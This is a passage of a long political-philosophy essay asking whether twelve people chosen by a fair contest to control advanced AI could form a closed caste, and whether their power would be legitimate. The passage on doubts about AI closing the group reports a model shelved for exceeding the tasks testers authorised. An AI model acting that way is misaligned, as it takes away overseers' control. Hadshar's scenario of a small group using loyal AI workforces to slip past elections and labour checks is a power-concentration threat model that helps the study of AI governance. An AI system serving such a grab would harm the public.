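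Herrnstein's critics mostly attacked other steps in his argument. Science for the People, a magazine of radical scientists, denied that IQ causes success at all and claimed there was no basis for saying that people inherit it. The argument against castes needs only a much weaker claim. Useem, a scholar interviewed by The Harvard Crimson, objected that American society had shown no steady trend towards openness, and that Herrnstein's predictions did not follow from his evidence. Later research supports Useem's first objection. Beckfield (2019), in *Rising inequality is not balanced by intergenerational mobility*, discusses a study of linked family records that found a long decline in American mobility since the 1850s.

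Low mobility is ambiguous evidence, though. *The Illusion of Social Mobility*, a 2026 essay, argues that a mature meritocracy might have little mobility because able parents have able children. This dispute about actual societies does not affect the fair contest, in which, by definition, upbringing is equal and ability wins the seats. Useem's second objection still applies. To get from "some extent" to a caste, Herrnstein would have to show that the winners' children would usually be able enough to win.

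### How often the winners' children would qualify

A calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that only the top 1 person in 1,000 qualifies for a seat. The cutoff is then about 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If a parent scores x, and the correlation between parent and child is r, the child's expected score is r times x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around it. Averaging over all parents above the cutoff gives the chance that a child of such a parent also exceeds it:

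| Correlation | Children of a qualifying parent who also qualify | Compared with the general rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (the equal society above) | 2.2 percent | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 5.4 percent | 54 times |
| 0.55 (the unequal society above) | 7.2 percent | 72 times |
| 0.7 | 16 percent | 160 times |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real population. They are low because an exceptional parent's child tends to be closer to the average than the parent is. Parents above the cutoff average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.5, their children average 1.68, which puts the typical child in the top 5 percent but far below the cutoff.

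The same percentages apply in reverse, because parents and children have the same spread of scores. At a correlation of 0.5, about 95 percent of the people who qualify are newcomers, meaning that the one parent measured did not qualify, even though a qualifying parent's child has a huge advantage over other children. The test of inheritance is whether members' children usually become members, and even at a correlation of 0.7, five in six do not. Someone who had only the figure of 54 times might well mistake the group for a caste.

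Seats are harder to keep in a family when there are only twelve. Suppose they go to the ablest of 12 million adults, or 1 in a million. If the correlation between parent and child ability is 0.5, a seat holder's child is more than 4,000 times as likely as other people to qualify, but the chance is only about 0.4 percent. If each holder had two children, at least one of the 24 would qualify in about one generation out of ten.

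The calculation's largest omission is the second parent. If both parents are above the 1-in-1,000 cutoff, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the child, and couples in general pair off at random, about 65 percent of their children qualify. A rule of marrying within the group, which castes commonly have, would therefore matter a great deal. Twelve people could hardly marry only among themselves, but they might well marry into a wider circle of very able people. The calculation also omits any help that holders give their children. It assumes that one accurate score captures ability and that the bell curve holds at its far end, where there are very few people to test it on.

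The economic historian Gregory Clark found that status lasts much longer in families than a parent-child correlation of 0.5 would suggest. His study *The inheritance of social status* (2023) used a genealogy of 422,374 English people between 1600 and 2022. The correlation in status between relatives fell to 79% of its previous value with each generation, and this rate was the same in 2022 as before industrialization. If a parent-child correlation of 0.5 halved with each later generation, the correlation between a person and their great-great-grandchildren would be only 0.06. At Clark's rate, it would be 0.25.

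Clark says the pattern matches a model in which status depends on genes and people marry partners much like themselves, with a genetic correlation of 0.57 between spouses. Each generation then keeps (1 + 0.57) / 2, or about 0.79, of the previous correlation. John Benning, Arbel Harpak and colleagues replied that families also pass on wealth and other advantages, so resemblance among relatives can't show that genes are responsible. Their objection seems right, because families that handed down money and connections and married into similar families could produce much the same figures.

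The difference matters for the fair contest, because equal upbringing would stop families from handing down better schools but not genes. Even if Clark is right about genes, persistent status falls far short of a hereditary hold on the top places. If the correlation across four generations is 0.25, about 1 percent of the great-great-grandchildren of someone in the top 1 in 1,000 would be in the top 1 in 1,000 themselves.

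### Wealth, wages and political influence

Advantage can spread across areas of life more easily than it can pass from parent to child, because a winner can turn success in one area into success in others within a single lifetime. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, describe a "homoploutic" class, from the Greek words for "same" and "wealth". Its members are in the top tenth of the population by labour income, such as salaries, by capital income, such as interest and dividends, and by total income. About 30 percent of the top tenth of Americans qualify, or 3 percent of the whole population.

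If wages and capital were unrelated, one tenth of one tenth of people, or 1 percent, would be in the top tenth for both. The American figure is about three times that. In Mexico the figure is below 1 percent, which suggests that high salaries and large fortunes there mostly belong to different people. The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden between 2 and 2.5 percent.

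Milanović (2025) reports that the American share rose from a fifth of the top tenth in the 1980s to almost a third. He and the economist Yonatan Berman estimate that this overlap alone explains about 20 percent of the increase in American income inequality since 1980. In China the share was 32 percent in 2013, the highest among the countries for which he gives figures.

Two sources of income protect a family better than one. A bad year in the stock market doesn't affect the salary, and someone who loses a job can live on investments for a while. In the Italian version, the class has an average capital income of $20,548 per person, or more than $80,000 a year for a family of four. Such families are less likely to drop out of the group after a single misfortune, which leaves fewer places for newcomers.

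Still, this elite is a class and not yet a caste. Having two kinds of income is only a small part of breadth. Milanović says nobody yet knows how many members inherited their capital and how many saved it from their salaries, so the test of inheritance can't yet be applied. He thinks the elite would become "impregnable" only when perhaps 80 or 90 percent of the top tenth belonged to it.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks the important change is happening among a much smaller group. In *The New Inequality*, Krugman (2026) argues that since about 2000 a growing share of the economy's rewards has gone to people who live overwhelmingly from what they own. The richest 1 percent of Americans held 23.2 percent of the country's wealth in 1979 and hold 38.3 percent now, he writes in *Elon Musk Shows Us Why Oligarchy is a Danger*, and most of the increase went to the top 0.01 percent. Both accounts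 could be true, since they describe groups of very different sizes. Three percent of Americans is about ten million people, and 0.01 percent is about 34,000. The smaller group is more like the people who hold controlling positions.

Krugman also gives evidence that wealth buys political influence. The 400 richest Americans own about 4 percent of the country's wealth, but 300 billionaires gave 19 percent of the reported contributions to federal campaigns in the 2024 election. Someone who can spend on that scale has a voice in politics that few other citizens have, though donations do not guarantee victory. Krugman expected that Musk's spending would probably not save the Republicans from a severe defeat in the 2026 midterm elections.

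A job at an AI company can now bring wages, capital and a share in controlling AI. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a chart by the financier Steven Rattner, who valued the stakes of about 5,300 Anthropic founders and employees at $433 billion after the first day. The bottom third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The average stake is roughly $82 million, though founders presumably hold much more than most of their staff. Few of these people hold controlling positions, and share prices can fall, but the example shows how quickly success in one field can bring wealth.

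The fair contest as described doesn't set the holders' pay, so a society could give the twelve average wages and forbid them to own shares. That would prevent the simplest way of turning power into wealth. But they would still decide who got access to the most capable AI system, and they could trade access for favours from politicians, employers or universities. Confining their advantage to one area of life would require somebody to monitor how they used that discretion.

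### What holders could do for their children

If seats were awarded on ability alone, most of the holders' children wouldn't get one, but parents don't normally leave their children's prospects to chance. Most people accept that parents should try to improve their children's lives and that all children should have equal opportunities, but the physicist Paul Dirac saw a conflict between these two principles. Svozil (2026) explains in *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* that if parents' sacrifices succeed, their children have better prospects than others, and if the state makes prospects strictly equal, the sacrifices can't improve a child's relative chances.

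Money makes the conflict worse over time. Svozil uses a simple equation in which a family's wealth in the next generation is its present wealth plus the return on it, plus what the family earns by working:

W(t+1) = (1 + r) W(t) + Y(t)

Suppose that wealth doubles in each generation, so r is 1, and that every family adds $1 million from work. One family starts with $10 million and another with nothing. After one generation they have $21 million and $1 million, and after three they have $87 million and $7 million. The gap has grown from $10 million to $80 million even though both families earned the same from work. The equation overstates this growth because families also spend money, pay tax and divide estates among several children. But it also leaves out the better schooling and health that wealth can buy, which would raise the richer family's earnings.

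The second condition of the fair contest, equal schooling and care for every child, therefore has to be met again in each generation, because parents keep passing advantages to their children. The twelve would be among the parents with the most to give, even without money. A holder who decides who may use the best AI system could let her own daughter learn from it while other children used an older one. By the time of the next contest, the daughter might really be one of the ablest candidates, much like the children in Williams's story whose parents could pay for the operation.

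Some advantages that parents confer are more objectionable than others. Svozil cites the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who defend reading to one's children and spending time with them as part of what makes family life valuable, but are more critical of elite private schools and large untaxed inheritances. Private access to a frontier model looks more like the private school. A society could forbid such access and still let parents read to their children, but only if it had authority over the people who controlled the model. In the fair contest it lacks that authority, because no outside body can overrule the twelve's decisions about access.

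AI could also change which advantages are worth inheriting. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem. Access to AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. If this held for work in general, Herrnstein's second premise would weaken, since success would depend less on inherited ability. But the article also predicts that automation will raise the return on wealth (a higher r in Svozil's equation). Families at the top might then keep their position through their wealth, even if their children were no cleverer than anyone else's.

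### Closing the contest without heirs

A group can close itself even if none of its members has children. The Catholic Church's College of Cardinals elects the pope, who appoints new cardinals. Priests in the Latin Church don't marry, so the college does not pass from father to son, but outsiders have no say in who joins it. The twelve could arrange something similar by keeping their seats for a long time, choosing their own successors, or using AI to do without the people who might otherwise stop them.

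The contest as described has no term of office. Suppose all twelve winners are 35 when they take their posts and stay until they are 75. A candidate who was a year too young for the contest would be 74 when the seats next became vacant. People in her generation would have no chance at the posts, whatever their talent or class. Fair equality of opportunity compares people born into different classes, so it would not obviously condemn this. The twelve could argue that their experience was valuable and that changing controllers during a dangerous training run would be reckless. Those might sometimes be good reasons, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when they are excuses.

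Holders who do retire could name their successors. Even if they sincerely picked the ablest person they knew, without favoring relatives or friends, they would probably pick someone who had worked with them, since nobody else would have experience of the most advanced systems. They could even keep an open examination but base it on knowledge that only their own staff could acquire. Every successor might be highly competent, but the group would still meet the closure test for a caste, though not the inheritance test.

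Past ruling groups could not do this entirely as they pleased, because they depended on other people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks this dependence could end. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she explained that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many people to cooperate, and that those people might refuse, which limits what the leaders can do. A small group with a large enough AI workforce could carry out such projects without them.

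Her argument has these steps:

1. AI systems eventually do most or all of the work that people now do.
2. People who control these systems no longer need many others to work for them.
3. Other people can then no longer gain anything by threatening to withhold their work.
4. Laws, elections and protests may continue, but they have much less effect on those in control.

She adds that AI would make it easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants to expand a project has to find, persuade and organize suitable people, and large organizations eventually become inefficient. The owner of an AI system can copy it as long as they can pay for the computing power. Wealth would therefore buy more power, which could bring in more wealth.

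In the future Hadshar describes, a country like the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties use biased AI systems from the big technology companies to select the candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the most generous payments from the state. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. People might be content, since they are getting richer. Inside the companies, AI systems loyal to a few people at the top could replace employees who might have objected.

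The twelve winners could follow this path without intending to seize power. They might automate their company because machines worked faster, and find years later that no strike or resignation could affect them. They could then cancel the next contest by not announcing it. Hadshar worries most about people who seek control deliberately, but she also thinks that economic change and people's declining ability to understand events could concentrate power with much less planning.

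### Reasons to doubt that AI would close the group

The argument depends heavily on its first step. Hadshar says that if AI stayed at the level it had reached when she spoke, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power. AI has advanced since then, but METR found in November 2026 that researchers at Anthropic still used the models mostly as assistants. The wider economy has changed less. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported in August that there was still no general jump in American unemployment clearly attributable to AI.

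An AI workforce would also have to obey. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to go beyond the tasks testers had authorised. A group that replaced its human staff with systems like that might lose control of them. Those who control advanced AI therefore have a selfish reason to keep capable people around. This protection would weaken if developers learned to make AI reliably loyal, so an advance in safety could make it easier for a small group to rule alone.

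Almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including many members of today's elite and the staff of rival AI companies. They would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate in time to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this is a serious objection, and she thinks AI could help large numbers of people coordinate. But the people in control may have better systems than their opponents, and gradual changes give nobody an obvious moment to resist.

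Some regimes with very concentrated power have fallen, which is also somewhat reassuring. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union fell behind rival states. Hadshar replies that a single world power would have no rivals to defeat or outcompete it, and that rival powers might use AI to enforce permanent agreements among themselves. But becoming the single world power would require much more than controlling the leading AI system in one country, and she admits that such agreements may be technically impossible.

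Attempts to prevent closure can also move power to someone else. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which might stop a company from taking over but make it easier for officials to abuse the same systems. If a legislature could dismiss the twelve, citizens would still have to be able to dismiss the legislature. The twelve will obey rules such as fixed terms and compulsory new contests most readily while they still need engineers, suppliers and the police to cooperate with them. If a society waited to introduce these rules until AI could do all of those people's work, it might have no way to enforce them.

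## Whether fair selection makes power legitimate

A tennis umpire who got the job through an uncle may still call every line correctly. A spectator with sharper eyes may see that a ball was out, but she can't award the point. When a properly appointed umpire makes an honest mistake, the call usually stands. So we can ask separately whether people got their positions fairly, whether they decide well, and whether they have the standing to decide for others. The twelve won their seats in a fair contest, which gives us some reason to expect good decisions. But nothing in the contest's description would give them standing. This matters even if they never close the contest to newcomers, because they decide for everyone else from their first day.

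Some philosophers think that enough ability, of the right kind, can give a person that standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Plato, who compared the state to a ship that only a true pilot can steer, and to Confucius and his followers, who wanted power to go to people with virtue and talent rather than noble blood. The Confucian argument rests mostly on results, since people live better under good rulers. But the spectator would also improve the results if she could overrule the umpire, so a modern defence has to explain why the ability to make better decisions would give anyone the right to make them.

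### Raz's service conception of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authorities are legitimate when they serve the people who must obey them. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

1. People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority's directives than if they don't.
2. On the matter in question, acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.
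3. The authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to those people.

Food safety is an example. Parents already have reason not to poison their children, but few of them can test an additive. If an agency's chemists can, parents do better by obeying its ban than by trusting their own judgement, and the ban should replace that judgement rather than be weighed alongside it. But parents shouldn't let an agency pick their spouses, even if it would pick well. Raz also accepted that authority varies from person to person. A chemist who understands an additive better than the agency does may have no duty to defer to the agency about it.

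The twelve could meet these conditions for some decisions. Most people can't tell whether a model that finds security flaws is safe to release, and they would do better to follow someone who can. Deciding what the system should be used for is different, because communities have reason to settle some of their aims themselves, even if someone else would choose better. The twelve would also have to base their decisions on the public's reasons, not their company's profits. And the contest shows only that the twelve are abler than the other candidates, whereas Raz asks whether people do better under the twelve than they otherwise would, perhaps under a regulator or an elected body with good advisers.

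In 2006 Raz added that people must be able to know who has legitimate authority over them, since they can't reliably follow an authority they identify only by luck. Kirby finds other passages in Raz that suggest the opposite. If the requirement holds, secrecy weakens the twelve's claim. Outsiders could hardly know that the controllers served them well if the controllers withheld the best evidence, as Anthropic withheld much of what METR found most informative.

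Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects that giving good guidance is not enough to give someone authority. If a pensions expert's instructions would make a saver much richer, the saver would be foolish to ignore them, but the expert would have no standing to demand obedience. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, reject both men's accounts and start from a more minimal idea of authority as whatever gives people reasons to act.

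*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) gives a better example for Raz. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and the only doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell a neighbour how to do it. The neighbour has a duty to save a life if he easily can, so he ought to do what the doctor says, because the doctor says it. Skill does seem to create authority here, but only over the resuscitation and only until the emergency ends. It wouldn't entitle the doctor to decide where the plane should land, or to stay in charge of the cabin afterwards.

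### Brennan's right to competent decisions

The American philosopher Jason Brennan starts from criminal trials in *Against Democracy* (2016). If jurors ignore the evidence, or convict a man because they dislike his race, they wrong him even if he happens to be guilty. Brennan extends this to politics:

1. Defendants have a right to a competent jury that acts in good faith, because its verdict can take away their liberty or property by force.
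2. Political decisions can also take away people's liberty or property by force.
3. So people have a right that whoever makes political decisions makes them competently and in good faith.
4. Voters often know too little to meet this standard, so a system that gave more power to informed people would be preferable if it worked better.

The last step is the most doubtful. Voters do badly in quizzes about politics, but Estlund (2007) notes in *Democratic Authority* that parents also do badly when pollsters question them about raising healthy and educated children, and we don't conclude that they can't do it.

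Even if Brennan is right about voters, his argument doesn't show that the twelve are entitled to rule. He claims only that incompetent people aren't entitled to rule, not that experts are. A court that takes away a drunk driver's licence doesn't give the country's best driver the use of everybody's car. The candidate who came thirteenth would also pass Brennan's test of competence, and an elected legislature that took expert advice seriously might too. The test also applies to each decision, so the twelve could not rely on having once won a contest. A jury that usually pays attention still wrongs a defendant if it sleeps through his case. Brennan's own proposals are milder than the fair contest. In one of them, a council of well-informed citizens may veto laws but can't make any.

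### Bell and Bai on political meritocracy

Two recent writers have revived the Confucian argument. Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist, argues in *The China Model* (2015) for democracy in local government, experiments at the middle levels and meritocracy at the top. He thinks national leaders need intellectual ability, social skill and virtue, and should prove these over decades in lower posts. Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a two-chamber legislature in *Against Political Equality* (2020). Voters would elect one chamber, and the other would consist of people selected for ability and virtue, for example by examination or by their record in lower office. Bai thinks ordinary people can tell whether their government serves them well. He is less confident that they will choose policies fair to people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations.

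His worry about people without a vote is the best argument here for insulating the controllers of AI from elections, since their decisions affect many such people. But neither writer would give the twelve power on the strength of a fair contest alone. Bell would first want to see how they had governed on a smaller scale, which would also give some evidence of restraint. Bai would want the rule of law and an elected chamber alongside them. Bell counts legitimacy among the main problems of political meritocracy, along with corruption and the hardening of the ruling group. He suggests that a government might need a referendum to show that people accept the system, but the twelve have never asked for anyone's acceptance.

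Bell's evidence is largely China's economic record, and it isn't clear that selection by merit produced that record. In a 2012 study of promotions within the Communist Party's Central Committee, the political scientist Victor Shih and colleagues found no evidence that an official's record on growth led to higher rank, though factional ties did help.

### The expert and the boss

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for concluding that someone should rule because they know more. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being right about what the law should be does not settle who should make it.

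Estlund does not deny that some people know better than others. In another essay Estlund states the case on the other side, that if some people know what a society should do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to see that it does it. He compares political rulers with doctors. Patients are wise to defer to a doctor's knowledge, but the doctor may operate mainly because they have consented. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other source. His argument that expertise can't be that source runs roughly as follows:

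1. A justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all qualified points of view.
2. Even where there are real experts on political questions, qualified points of view disagree about who they are.
3. So the experts' knowledge does not justify their rule.

Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, do not count as "qualified", but some false views do. Estlund thinks that even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, this would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

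The economist Bryan Caplan challenged this in a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). Estlund had argued there that voters could reasonably doubt whether economists know best. In *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too, and that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mainly stops the majority from bossing consumers around. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that "because I know best" seems a better reason for power than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's requirement assumed democracy from the start.

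Estlund can answer the complaint about numbers, since he doesn't think a majority's size makes it right. He doesn't think democracy's fairness is enough either, because a country could then replace elections with coin tosses, which are just as fair and much cheaper. Democracy must also do better than chance at finding good policies. Estlund compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. But he only conjectures that there is no undemocratic system that all qualified views could accept as better, and his argument will seem circular until someone explains, without presupposing democracy, which views are qualified. Viehoff cites critics who doubt that anyone can do this in a principled way, or that requiring agreement among qualified views excludes every kind of rule by experts.

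The requirement is more convincing for some of the twelve's decisions than for others. Reasonable people would hardly dispute that a good security engineer can find flaws in software, but they could easily dispute that she knows how much risk hospitals should bear so that medical research can go faster. They would also disagree about how heavily the contest should weigh technical skill against judgement and restraint.

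Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without requiring that everyone find a justification acceptable. Experts can help people only if people can identify them more reliably than they can solve the original problem themselves. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell a good shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. But people have to use their own moral views to judge whether someone's moral decisions are good. In a society where these views differ widely, people will pick different moral experts, so no expert will have the authority over nearly everyone that a government needs.

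He also separates two claims that people often confuse when they discuss expert rule. One is that people must obey certain individuals because they are experts. The other is that experts should fill certain offices, whose authority comes from somewhere else, such as a legal system that lets people coordinate their lives. Suppose a clerical error gives a seat to the candidate who really came thirteenth. If the office has authority, she now has it, and the abler candidate who lost the seat does not. So ability may be an excellent reason to choose someone for an office, but the contest can't justify the office's power.

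### Domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that unchecked power wrongs people even when its holders use it kindly. In *Republicanism* (1997) he imagines a slave whose master is so gentle that he never interferes with her. She does as she likes, but only because he lets her. His argument, applied to the twelve, is this:

1. People are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, without their having any control over that power.
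2. The twelve can cut people off from the most capable AI system, or change what it does for them, and nobody outside can stop them.
3. So the twelve make other people less free, even if they never misuse their position.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies Pettit's test to an imagined superintelligent AI that governs people. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. The same reasoning would apply to a human ruler.

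Some philosophers of freedom doubt that the slave has lost anything if her master is certain never to interfere. Pettit can reply that she must still keep his goodwill, so she watches his moods and is careful about what she says. A hospital that relied on the twelve's system would have similar reasons to hesitate before criticizing them. These effects make the objection less abstract, but they also make it partly a claim about how people behave, and that claim would be weaker if the hospital had a good alternative supplier.

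The defender of the twelve might press that point by arguing that they only decide whom to supply and with what, and that a baker may refuse a customer without ruling over him. The comparison works as long as there are other bakers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which a few AI companies control a large part of the world's cognitive labour and could impose the equivalent of a national strike on a country by denying it access. How far the twelve dominate other people therefore depends on how much better their system is than the next best one, and on how much of ordinary life comes to run on it.

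A more troublesome objection is that domination, on Pettit's definition, seems to be everywhere. Any five strong neighbours could gang up on a sixth. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, concludes that the mere possibility of interference can't be what is wrong. Pettit would answer that law and public opinion check the neighbours. The neighbours would have to organize, break the law and escape the police, whereas the twelve would only have to meet and agree. That difference is large but still one of degree, so Pettit's theory needs an account of how much checking is enough.

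### Standing below another person

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people's real objection is to being set beneath somebody else. Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that equality concerns how people relate to one another as much as what each of them has. She distinguishes hierarchies of command, of esteem and of standing, where standing concerns whose interests count. A hierarchy of command can exist without the others, so the twelve would keep their command even if they earned average wages and their names were secret. In *Private Government* (2017), which is mainly about employers, Anderson describes authorities who can give people orders and treat the reasons as none of their business. The twelve would have that kind of authority over anyone whose work depended on their system.

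Kolodny's objection can be put as an argument:

1. People have a complaint if others hold lasting power over them that they do not hold in return, unless something about the relationship tempers it.
2. The twelve hold such power over everyone else.
3. The conditions of the fair contest do not temper it.
4. So other people have a complaint, even if the twelve decide well.

Giving everybody an equal chance to be one of the twelve is not enough to make their power legitimate. Suppose two friends toss a fair coin to decide which of them will obey the other for life. The loser becomes a servant even though both had the same chance of winning. Elections are different because the voters keep an equal opportunity to influence what happens next, and can use it against the people they elected.

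Another reply is that the objection condemns too much, since it would also apply to airline captains, whose passengers must follow orders and can't give them in return. Kolodny allows for such cases because he thinks some conditions temper a hierarchy. The captain's power lasts a few hours and concerns only the flight, the passengers chose to board, and the airline and the courts can hold her accountable. All of these conditions seem to be missing from the fair contest for control of advanced AI.

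Some people might still accept a lower place if they got enough in exchange. A patient with an incurable disease would probably not care much about being socially inferior to the twelve if their system found a cure. Kolodny doesn't have to deny this, because a real complaint can matter less than a life. The cure may well depend on very able people running the system, but the twelve would also have to show that it depends on nobody being able to overrule them.

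### Judges and central bankers

Democracies already give much power to unelected people chosen for their ability, and they would have to stop if such power were always wrong. In England and Wales an independent commission selects judges on merit, and judges can send people to prison. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set the interest rate, which affects nearly every mortgage in the country. Some people dispute how much power these officials should have, but few think their positions are illegitimate in the way that a dictator's is.

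Nor do their defenders usually say that ability is enough. The two institutions have several other features that the fair contest lacks:

| Feature | British judges | Bank of England rate-setters | The twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing law | Statute and common law | Act of Parliament of 1998 | None mentioned |
| Limited mandate | Decide only the cases that come to them, under existing law | Aim for an inflation target that the government sets | No limit |
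| Public reasons | Published judgments | Minutes, reports and testimony to Parliament | None required |
| Appeal or override | Higher courts; Parliament can change the law | Treasury can give directions in an extreme emergency; Parliament can change the law | Ruled out |
| Removal | Both houses of Parliament can have a senior judge dismissed | Fixed terms, and dismissal of members unfit for the post | Ruled out |

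Each feature answers a different complaint. An authorizing law explains why the office has power at all, which Viehoff's distinction leaves open. A limited mandate keeps the holder from deciding what the community's aims should be. The Bank, for example, doesn't choose its 2 percent inflation target, but if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor must write the government an open letter explaining why. Published reasons let outsiders see whether the holder has decided on proper grounds. Appeal and removal give people some control over the power, as Pettit requires, and make officials answerable to bodies in which citizens have a say.

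These controls needn't be used often. Parliament has removed a senior judge only once, in 1830, when it dismissed the Irish judge Jonah Barrington for taking money that belonged to his court. Judges would probably lose much of their independence if politicians removed them often. But judges and everyone who appears before them know that a judge who sold verdicts could not stay in office.

The US Supreme Court is a harder case because it has more in common with the twelve. Its justices serve for life, no higher court can correct them, and Congress can't reverse their reading of the constitution with an ordinary law. But elected politicians choose them, Congress can impeach them, they have to wait for cases and publish opinions, and they depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks these controls aren't enough, and that courts should not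 be able to strike down laws in a well-functioning democracy. The dispute suggests that unelected power grows more controversial as the controls on it weaken, even when nobody questions the holders' ability.

Copying these controls into an AI company might not be enough. According to Rost, central banks are accountable because they publish minutes, testify before legislatures and depend on politicians for appointments. These checks work independently, so if a bank explains itself badly, politicians can still replace its leaders. But every check requires overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves, which legislators can do using staff economists and published inflation figures. Rost argues that if the ruler were a superintelligent AI, the checks would all fail together because the overseers could no longer evaluate anything it did.

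The twelve are human, so a bright official could follow their reasoning if they were willing to explain it. But they might prepare every explanation with a model that the official has never used. A parliamentary committee could then question them but would have no way to check their answers. So the overseers, like any outside critic, would need access to the system, as well as expert staff who did not work for the twelve.

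### What heads of AI companies say about their standing

In November 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. According to Rogelberg's Fortune article *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2026), Cooper then asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." CBS News' article on the interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, includes the remark about his discomfort but not this exchange.

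The reply is candid, but a judge could truthfully say the same. The rest of the table shows how Amodei differs from a judge. CBS noted that Congress had not required commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, so companies and their leaders largely policed themselves. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote two months later that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was far from clear whether its institutions were ready.

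His critics doubt his motives. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) observed that he was asking for the kind of regulation that his company could afford. After Anthropic disclosed an AI-powered cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who publicized it of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. The critics may be right about some of his proposals. But he could be self-interested and still describe his own position accurately, and nobody in this dispute claims that the public authorized him.

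Amodei has continued to make such decisions in the meantime. In February 2026, hours after the US military moved against Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, he gave CBS another interview. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* opens with the reporter asking why he won't release the company's AI to the US without restrictions. Both the question and the dispute presupposed that the choice was largely his. He could reply that handing the choice to the military would not obviously give ordinary citizens more control, and that somebody has to decide until there is a law. That is a reasonable defence of acting as a caretaker, but it weakens the longer the arrangement lasts.

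Good intentions also come under pressure. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic faces "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there, himself included, to let their values govern their actions. One resignation letter is weak evidence about a whole company, but Sharma had watched from the inside as people's restraint was tested, which selectors can't do.

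In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Bloomberg conference that people shouldn't trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did fire him that November. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back, with a mostly new board. So the board's formal power to remove him was weaker than he had suggested. The staff had a good deal of power, but only because the company couldn't operate without them, and advanced AI may make them less necessary. The public had no part in his removal or his return.

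### Able, few or answerable to nobody

We can find out what makes the twelve's rule illegitimate by changing one feature of the fair contest at a time. Suppose first that a lottery fills the seats, giving people of average ability the same powers. Everyone else is still subject to a power they can't check, and the decisions are now likely to be worse. So the twelve's ability isn't what makes their rule illegitimate. Ability is a problem only when somebody claims that it confers a right to rule.

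If the same contest filled 12,000 seats, the holders would find it harder to conspire and one of them would be more likely to object to a bad plan, so the danger would be smaller. But outsiders would still have no way to appeal the holders' decisions or vote them out. Conversely, a single official can run a food-safety agency without anyone calling it tyranny if a minister can dismiss her and a court can overturn her rulings. Having few decision-makers does not by itself make power illegitimate, though it makes unchecked power worse and, for Kolodny, also increases the inequality between those who decide and those who don't.

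In a final variation, the same winners hold the twelve seats, but a law defines what they may decide, they must publish their reasons, and an elected legislature can reverse their decisions and dismiss them. They now look much more like the Monetary Policy Committee. Estlund could accept them if reasonable citizens could endorse the arrangement, and Pettit and Kolodny would have far less to object to. The contest also becomes useful, because once the office has a proper basis, the public has good reason to want the ablest people in it.

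The twelve's rule is illegitimate chiefly because they answer to nobody. A single act of approval would not fix this. If an elected legislature passed a law giving them permanent and unlimited control, they would still answer to nobody, and people who came of age later would never have agreed to their rule. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature can't hand its lawmaking power to others, because it holds that power only on the people's behalf. The same reasoning applies to power over an AI system that affects people as much as laws do.

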